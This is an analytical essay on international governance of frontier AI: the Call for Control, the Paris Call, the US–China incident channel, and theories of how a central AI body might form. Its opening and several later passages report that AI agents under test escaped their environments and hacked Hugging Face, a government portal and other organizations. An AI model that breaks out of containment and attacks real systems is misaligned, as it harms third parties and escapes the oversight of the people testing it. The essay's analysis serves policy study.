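From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and software for AI developers. METR, a research organization that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI's agents also hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

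People in the industry reacted before most governments did. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by the end of July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had asked for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

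A slowdown would cost these companies money, so their support for one is better evidence of alarm than a general appeal for good governance would be. They may also have had a commercial motive, since a slowdown that applied to every developer would protect those already in the lead.

### What the Call for Control asks and who signed it

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at the UN in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

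- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
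- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

The third request describes most of what a central AI governance body would do, but only as an idea for states to explore. The demand for mandatory testing is also weaker than it sounds, because it is addressed to companies and does not call on governments to make it law. Some press reports made the Call sound stronger. For example, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections itself.

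The initiators deliberately left the institution's form open. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared it to the IAEA. Stubb also preferred that model, inside the UN, but DCNews quotes him as saying he didn't want people to reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the proposal, because those groups are more focused.

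Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed when the Call was launched. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (which supplied two leaders), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the count had risen to 21 countries a day later, still without the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. In November the UN's technology envoy put the number at 32 states. President Donald Trump's statements that month make it very unlikely that the United States has since signed.

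The Call's thirty-two supporting states are about a sixth of the UN's members, but they have a smaller share of the technology. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at over 80 percent. Even if the Call's supporters had all the rest, they would have less than a fifth.

### Washington, Paris and Shenzhen

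The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council two days after the Call. Later that week, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents got into Chinese infrastructure during a test, for example, Beijing would need a quick way to find out whether the attack was deliberate.

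On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that the companies' commitments are voluntary and that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

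The French president, Emmanuel Macron, held his remote meeting on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting Paris Call. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, building on the work of the network of AI institutes. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

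Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands were the first to sign the Paris Call, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States was not one of the six. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement. According to dpa-AFX, Macron has since suggested remedying this by making agreement to the principles a condition for market access. A large group of countries could enforce that condition without American or Chinese consent, but the signatories have not adopted it.

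Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

### Did the incidents cause the response?

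Some of the political response had started before July. The Paris meeting continued talks that leaders and AI companies had held at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, and the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA dates from 2023. García-Montoya and Mahoney's rival explanation, in which many ordinary causes push in the same direction, therefore deserves some weight.

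The incidents seem to have increased the urgency of creating an institution, and political support for it, more than they changed what people wanted it to do. The Call cites systems that evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real computers, and Støre said he had launched it in response to warnings from people at AI companies.

People also drew different lessons from the breaches. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun attributes them mainly to engineering failures, which would make better test environments the obvious remedy. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says society is losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking. A government that accepts either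 diagnosis has little reason to found an international body, even if it takes the breaches seriously.

### Whose constraints have loosened

An AI company that is alone in asking for a slowdown risks losing customers and investors to its rivals. This risk fell in September, when three competitors asked for one within days of each other. Most governments that signed the Call already had fewer constraints, because they host no leading developer and would give up little by supporting oversight of other countries' companies.

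The American government has become much more willing to intervene in its AI industry. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, described one case in July. An export-control order had taken Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use it. The administration also decided for a time whether British officials could test new models. These interventions, by an administration that rejects global rules, suggest that constraints on national control have loosened while those on international control have not.

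Trump has also not refused cooperation altogether. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch it, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that he wanted the United States and China to expand their cooperation on it. Xi urged both countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China therefore sounds more favourable to joint safety work than the United States. But governments can coordinate without admitting foreign inspectors, and Xi did not offer to admit any.

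The table applies the signs of a critical juncture to a central AI body and to the channel between the United States and China.

| Sign | Central AI body | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| A specific rule or body is in question. | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| A government that used to block change now proposes it. | No | Partly; Trump had stressed beating China. |
| Rival plans exist in a form that governments could adopt. | Private drafts, but no text that a group of governments supports | A short agreement that does not define an incident |
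| A few people can settle the matter and have real alternatives. | Trump and Xi can each block it, and neither has proposed it. | Trump and Xi can settle it. |
| Informed people disagree about how it will end. | Less so; even a US–China treaty looks remote. | Yes, about whether it will work |
| Leaders blame the existing arrangement as well as a culprit. | The Call's signatories want stronger oversight. | Both governments accept that they need better communication. |
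| Supporters have the votes to ratify. | No; a treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate. | The two leaders need no treaty. |
| The pressure lasts until ratification. | Unknown | Unknown; the channel was not operational in mid-November. |

The channel shows considerably more of the signs than the central body does. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. But Chan thought a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

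### An open juncture

Supporters of a central body can point to how quickly governments have moved. Within twelve weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, leaders from 20 countries had backed exploring an institution, the two main AI powers had agreed on a channel, and six American companies had signed the White House Accord. More opportunities are coming. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement.

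Progress has been slower than after Chernobyl, though. States adopted two conventions five months after that accident. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments have not begun to negotiate a text on a central body. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because in 1986 the IAEA had guidelines to work from and the Soviet Union supported the conventions. But the lack of similar guidelines and of support from a major power are also reasons to doubt that the choice is open now.

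Capoccia and Kelemen look for options that leaders narrowly rejected, and this test also counts against an open juncture for a central body. Trump could have signed the Call, which would have committed him only to exploring an institution, but there is no public sign that his administration came close to signing. Negotiations over the incident channel offer more plausible alternatives, since the two governments could still define an incident narrowly or broadly.

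### A near miss

An attempt counts as a near miss only if there is evidence that a central body came close to existing. The European Defence Community had a signed treaty and the approval of four parliaments before it failed, whereas the central AI body has neither. It is also too early to say the attempt has failed, since the defence plan took almost four years to fail.

An agreed slowdown among developers is a better candidate for a near miss. In mid-September, the heads of three leading companies supported slower development, and two weeks later their companies signed an accord on voluntary safety measures. Their public statements do not show whether they were close to agreeing on a slowdown or merely approved of the idea. They might also have disagreed as soon as they had to decide who would slow down first. A joint draft with dates and conditions would be much stronger evidence.

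### A juncture that is settling elsewhere

Accascina argues that governments and companies are already settling how the world will govern AI for decades. He points to voluntary testing agreements between developers and the governments that host them, to company initiatives and to export controls. He expects governments to extend these arrangements because that will be easier than building a multilateral alternative. The events since July mostly fit his account. Washington responded to the breaches with a voluntary accord and a bilateral channel, while the British government asked Washington for access to new models instead of demanding a common right to test them.

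Nagar and Eaves reached a similar conclusion in May, before the breaches. They treat AI as a critical juncture for national institutions and expect those institutions to diverge more if AI capabilities grow quickly and stay in a few countries. Their historical model is the Black Death, after which workers gained power in Western Europe while serfdom grew stronger in the East. They use "critical juncture" to mean the shock itself, which magnifies small existing differences. A technology that spreads over decades does not by itself meet Capoccia and Kelemen's stricter definition.

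Accascina still thinks a multilateral arrangement is possible. He proposes that the UN start with a small evaluation unit, to which developers would extend their existing voluntary agreements. His precedent is the IAEA, which the rival nuclear powers helped to create between 1953 and 1957 although this had seemed politically impossible. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because an AI body would have to examine developers in the two leading countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, whose compulsory inspections came to apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons.

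Of the three readings, this one fits the record best so far, but the new arrangements have not yet locked anyone in. The White House can abandon a voluntary accord with few consequences, and it imposed and lifted the restriction on British testing within the same year. The incident channel has hardly any staff or procedures that anyone would defend. Levitsky and Murillo's argument implies that companies will not invest much in rules they expect to change.

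Worsening relations between Washington and Beijing could also disrupt the arrangements. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington politics among the threats to their détente. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Evidence that would decide between the readings

The US government's position would be the best evidence of whether a juncture is open. If it supported talks on a body with verification powers, or sent officials to negotiate one, the main obstacle would have weakened. A Chinese proposal to let foreign experts examine Chinese models would matter almost as much. More signatures from countries without leading AI developers would add little, unless those countries made access to their markets depend on compliance, as Macron suggested.

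Internal papers might show that 2026 was a near miss, in which American or Chinese officials had prepared to accept international verification and a single decision stopped them. Without such papers, people may later call the year a missed opportunity simply because many governments had expressed support.

The important evidence for the third reading is what people spend and build. The two governments might agree on what counts as an incident, appoint permanent staff to the channel and start using it. Developers might organise their testing around American approval, and other governments might sign separate access agreements with Washington. Each step would give more people a reason to keep the arrangement. The new US Congress, which meets in January after Republican losses in the midterm elections, could reinforce this effect by writing national testing or reporting duties into law.

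The next serious incident will be the clearest test, particularly if it harms both the United States and China. If the two governments handle it through the channel and their own agencies, and then strengthen only those, that will strongly support the third reading. If they ask other states to help verify what happened, that will show that the choice of a central body was still open.

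## What each theory predicts and advises for building a central AI body

The spillover and critical-juncture accounts make different predictions about a central AI body, even if no further serious AI incident occurs. The table lists these predictions, which are inferences from the two theories and from past cases, not forecasts that either school has published.

| | Spillover | Critical juncture |
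|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A shared task runs into trouble, for example when two institutes disagree about whether a model is safe to release. | A shock alarms the American and Chinese leaders at the same time. |
| First function | One narrow service, such as certifying test results that several governments accept | Standards, verification and emergency meetings, all in one founding text |
| Founding members | Governments whose institutes already test models together | The United States and China, with other states joining a text they did little to write |
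| Speed | Years or decades, with new tasks in quiet periods too | About 5 to 13 months from shock to agreement, as after Chernobyl and the 1973 oil crisis, then little change |
| Source of enforcement power | Developers need the body's certificate to sell their models. | The founding treaty gives the body powers, and its strongest members back them. |
| What would refute it | Joint work keeps causing serious problems and members do nothing about them. | A body gains binding powers over a leading AI state in a quiet period. |

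A crisis could fit either the critical-juncture account or failing forward, depending on its cause. Under failing forward, gaps in an existing institution cause the crisis, so an incident would fit that account if it exposed a weakness in work that governments already shared. The July breaches did not expose such a weakness, because they began in a company's own test environment.

A UN body might start with capacity-building, which neither theory predicts. Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A body that trained officials and shared computing power would help poorer states, but it could do this without inspecting AI developers.

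### Tests in 2027

Several events in 2027 will show whether existing AI bodies gain authority in ordinary times.

| Date | Event | Result that would favour spillover | Result that would favour the critical-juncture account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The US–China trade truce runs out. | Officials keep working together on AI incidents and testing even if the truce lapses. | AI talks stop when relations worsen and restart only after a shock. |
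| 3–4 May | Second UN Global Dialogue, New York | States propose a new joint task to fix a problem in their existing work. | States agree on general priorities and leave institutions as they are. |
| 21–22 June | AI summit, Geneva | Ministers give the network of AI institutes permanent staff or a new task. | Ministers issue another declaration. |
| September | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | The General Assembly asks the Scientific Panel to check tests as well as assess evidence. | The Assembly leaves existing mandates much as they are. |

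According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the UN meeting in New York. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the UN's September review. The chairs of the first Dialogue found that governments still disagreed about what form institutions should take.

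The Geneva summit is a better test of spillover than of the critical-juncture account. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI. These ministers could approve a modest new task, but the few leaders who could found a central body are not the main invitees. Swiss members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups want their government to aim for verifiable results, while the minister Albert Rösti wants minimal regulation. If a shock occurs, Britain's G20 presidency, which lasts all year, is a more likely setting for a founding agreement.

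A year without new powers would fit both theories, because spillover can take much longer than a year. But new authority over an unwilling developer or state, gained without a shock, would be strong evidence for spillover.

### What spillover advises

If spillover is the better guide, supporters of a central body should choose small tasks that governments cannot complete without taking on further tasks. Accepting each other's test results is a better choice than a general exchange of views, because governments would then need checks on laboratories and a way to settle disagreements.

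The American and Chinese governments have chosen tasks that might work this way. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, alongside the planned incident channel. A government that received an alert would want to know which model was involved and whether anyone had stopped it. Both governments would then need technical staff who could answer quickly and rules to protect company secrets, but these needs can arise only once the channel works.

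Linking the Paris Call's promises on testing and incident warnings could have a similar effect. If each serious warning led to a joint test of the model involved, the participants would soon have to decide who could demand access to that model.

Spillover also needs staff who work for the body itself, have funding for several years and can propose new tasks. Members could let them choose test methods and publish comparisons unless all members object. The United States and China would be more likely to accept staff who are free to choose methods than staff who could decide what happens after a failed test.

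### What the critical-juncture account advises

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online. The states that completed the UN Charter in San Francisco worked from a draft by the main powers, but the only blueprints for a central AI body are private.

The governments behind the Call for Control could start to close this gap. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) shows that António Guterres endorsed the Call's request for a new institution on the day the Call was launched. The signatories could draft treaty articles on the hardest matters, such as what counts as an incident, how inspectors get access and which states must ratify. They could also provide for provisional application, as the founders of the International Energy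 Agency did.

A coalition also needs American senators who would vote for a treaty and Chinese officials who have already discussed its terms. Experts who can quickly establish what happened in an accident would help governments agree on a remedy.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, observes that governments often draw on existing institutions and policy texts during unexpected change, because this can be quicker than developing something new. This is a reason to place a draft with an organization that governments already use, and to correct weak texts early, since officials may use them in an emergency.

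### Rules that are hard to change later

Path dependence matters however a body begins. *International AI Institutions* lists the rules for updating a body's mandate as an open question. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, suggest keeping a body adaptable through periodic renegotiation, a modular structure that members can extend, rules based on principles, and expiry dates. Older treaties show that these devices work only if the right states can use them.

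The UN Charter has a review clause that put a conference to revise the Charter on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955 if none had taken place by then. The Assembly agreed in principle to hold one but never did, and any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the resulting amendments. A review clause for an AI body would do equally little if the states that benefit from the body's rules could veto every change.

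Expiry dates force a decision, so it matters who can renew the arrangement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members to decide by majority vote, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in 1995. Had renewal required unanimity, any member could have demanded concessions in return for its vote. Short expiry dates also discourage developers from investing in compliance. A better design would put expiry dates on technical limits and make the inspectorate permanent.

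A treaty can also make some changes easier than others. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. Tightening the limits on a listed chemical is easier, because if members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones can bind them all. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification for new inspection powers but let a large majority lower a limit on computation.

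The United States and China would probably insist on a say in such votes. In MIRI's draft treaty, an emergency change to a threshold lapses unless both approve it. If the change instead stood unless both rejected it, either power could keep a stricter limit in force on its own. That would protect against drift, but a power that expected to want looser limits would have a strong reason not to join. If votes depend on economic or computing strength, the founders should also make voting shares update automatically, to avoid a deadlock like the one at the International Monetary Fund.

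### One central body or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of other organizations to compare a central AI body with several smaller ones. They find that central bodies can have great influence. For example, environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy through the Kigali Amendment. A single forum would also spare poorer states and civil society groups the cost of attending many meetings.

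However, central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, whereas the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. This comparison overstates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered services and patents and founded the World Trade Organization. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and an ineffective body may hinder a better arrangement.

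Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralization itself. They think a well-designed body could be beneficial, but warn that locking in a poor one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In 2020 they recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled gaps. Six years later, the national institutes coordinate some of their methods, but no worldwide body has filled the gaps in incident reporting or access to models.

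Roberts and colleagues, who prefer to strengthen existing forums, doubt that the IAEA is a good precedent. It was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when governments agreed far more about the danger of nuclear weapons than they do about AI. The climate panel similarly built on decades of scientific cooperation. Roberts and colleagues want an expert body to set common goals for existing forums. They suggest the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps with a mandate from the G20, which has already delegated work on international tax to the OECD.

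Roberts and colleagues' own evidence also shows the limits of weak forums. All 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but those that then did nothing faced no consequences. When the paper was written, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on the proposed policy tools.

Supporters of a new institution, such as the Call's signatories and the scientists who wrote in October, want functions that existing AI bodies lack. Stix supports their case on practical grounds, arguing that creating a purpose-built institution may be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one. This depends on how much the old one would have to change. An existing forum would need little change to publish better test methods, but none can order an American or Chinese developer to admit inspectors.

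The dispute is partly about what inspectors could monitor. Roberts and colleagues argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. Cihon and colleagues point out that the supply of computing power is highly concentrated. Both draft treaties assume that inspectors can count chips. If developers learn to build dangerous models with little hardware, a central inspectorate will be much less useful.

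Governments could create new powers without creating a new organization, by writing a treaty that gives inspection powers to a unit inside an existing body. That unit would run the same risk as WHO's AIDS programme did.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented probabilities helps to compare founding a body in a crisis with building it step by step. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a window opens in which governments would consider a central body. The chance of at least one window in five years is

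1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If supporters have a 30 percent chance of success once a window opens, the founding route has about a 12 percent chance of succeeding (0.41 × 0.3).

The step-by-step route might need three successes, such as common tests, shared incident reports and a right to inspect. If each has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole route has a 22 percent chance (0.6³). At 40 percent each, it has a 6 percent chance. The two routes are equally likely to succeed when each step has just under a 50 percent chance, so fairly small disagreements about those chances can change which route looks more likely.

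| Changed assumption | Chance of a central body |
|---|---|
| Founding route, yearly chance of a window 5 percent | 7 percent |
| Founding route, yearly chance of a window 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Founding route, 10 percent chance of success in a window | 4 percent |
| Founding route, 50 percent chance of success in a window | 20 percent |
| Two steps at 60 percent each | 36 percent |
| Five steps at 60 percent each | 8 percent |
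| Three steps at 90, 90 and 10 percent | 8 percent |

The last row probably best matches the position of AI. Governments have found it fairly easy to run joint tests and agree on methods, but none of the leading AI states has accepted international inspectors. The average chance of success per step in that row is above 60 percent, yet the route usually fails because the last step is so hard.

A common cause behind the steps would have the opposite effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the United States favours cooperation. If it does, each step has a 90 percent chance of success, and if it does not, each has a 30 percent chance. The average chance for each step is still 60 percent, but the chance of completing all three is 38 percent instead of 22 percent, because a government that accepts one step is likely to accept the next.

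The calculation also assumes that all three steps fit into five years, which is fast by European standards. If they take ten, a window for the founding route has ten years to open, and that route's chance of success rises to about 20 percent. This is close to the 22 percent chance that all three steps succeed if each has a 60 percent chance.

Supporters can also pursue both routes, and small steps may make success in a crisis more likely. Take the case in which the first two steps have a 90 percent chance each, so there is an 81 percent chance of completing both. Suppose that governments finish them before any window opens, and that trained testers and common methods then raise the chance of success in a window from 30 to 50 percent. The founding route's overall chance is now

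0.41 × (0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 0.3) = 0.19

It has risen from 12 to 19 percent, although the third step is still almost hopeless in ordinary times. The IAEA's guidelines had a similar effect after Chernobyl.

But small steps could also reduce the chance of success. Governments might cite the existing network as proof that they had already acted, or give it a minor new task to avoid founding something stronger. If completing the two steps lowered the chance of success in a window to 20 percent, the founding route's overall chance would fall to 9 percent. Supporters can reduce this risk by publishing what the existing bodies cannot do, for instance by listing the models that national institutes asked to test but could not.

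The calculation also counts every central body as a success, even a badly designed one. If half the bodies that governments set up in a hurry are badly designed, the founding route's 12 percent includes only a 6 percent chance of a good one. A window isn't desirable in itself either, since it would probably open only after a serious accident. Better joint testing might prevent that accident, which would make a central body less likely but leave people safer.
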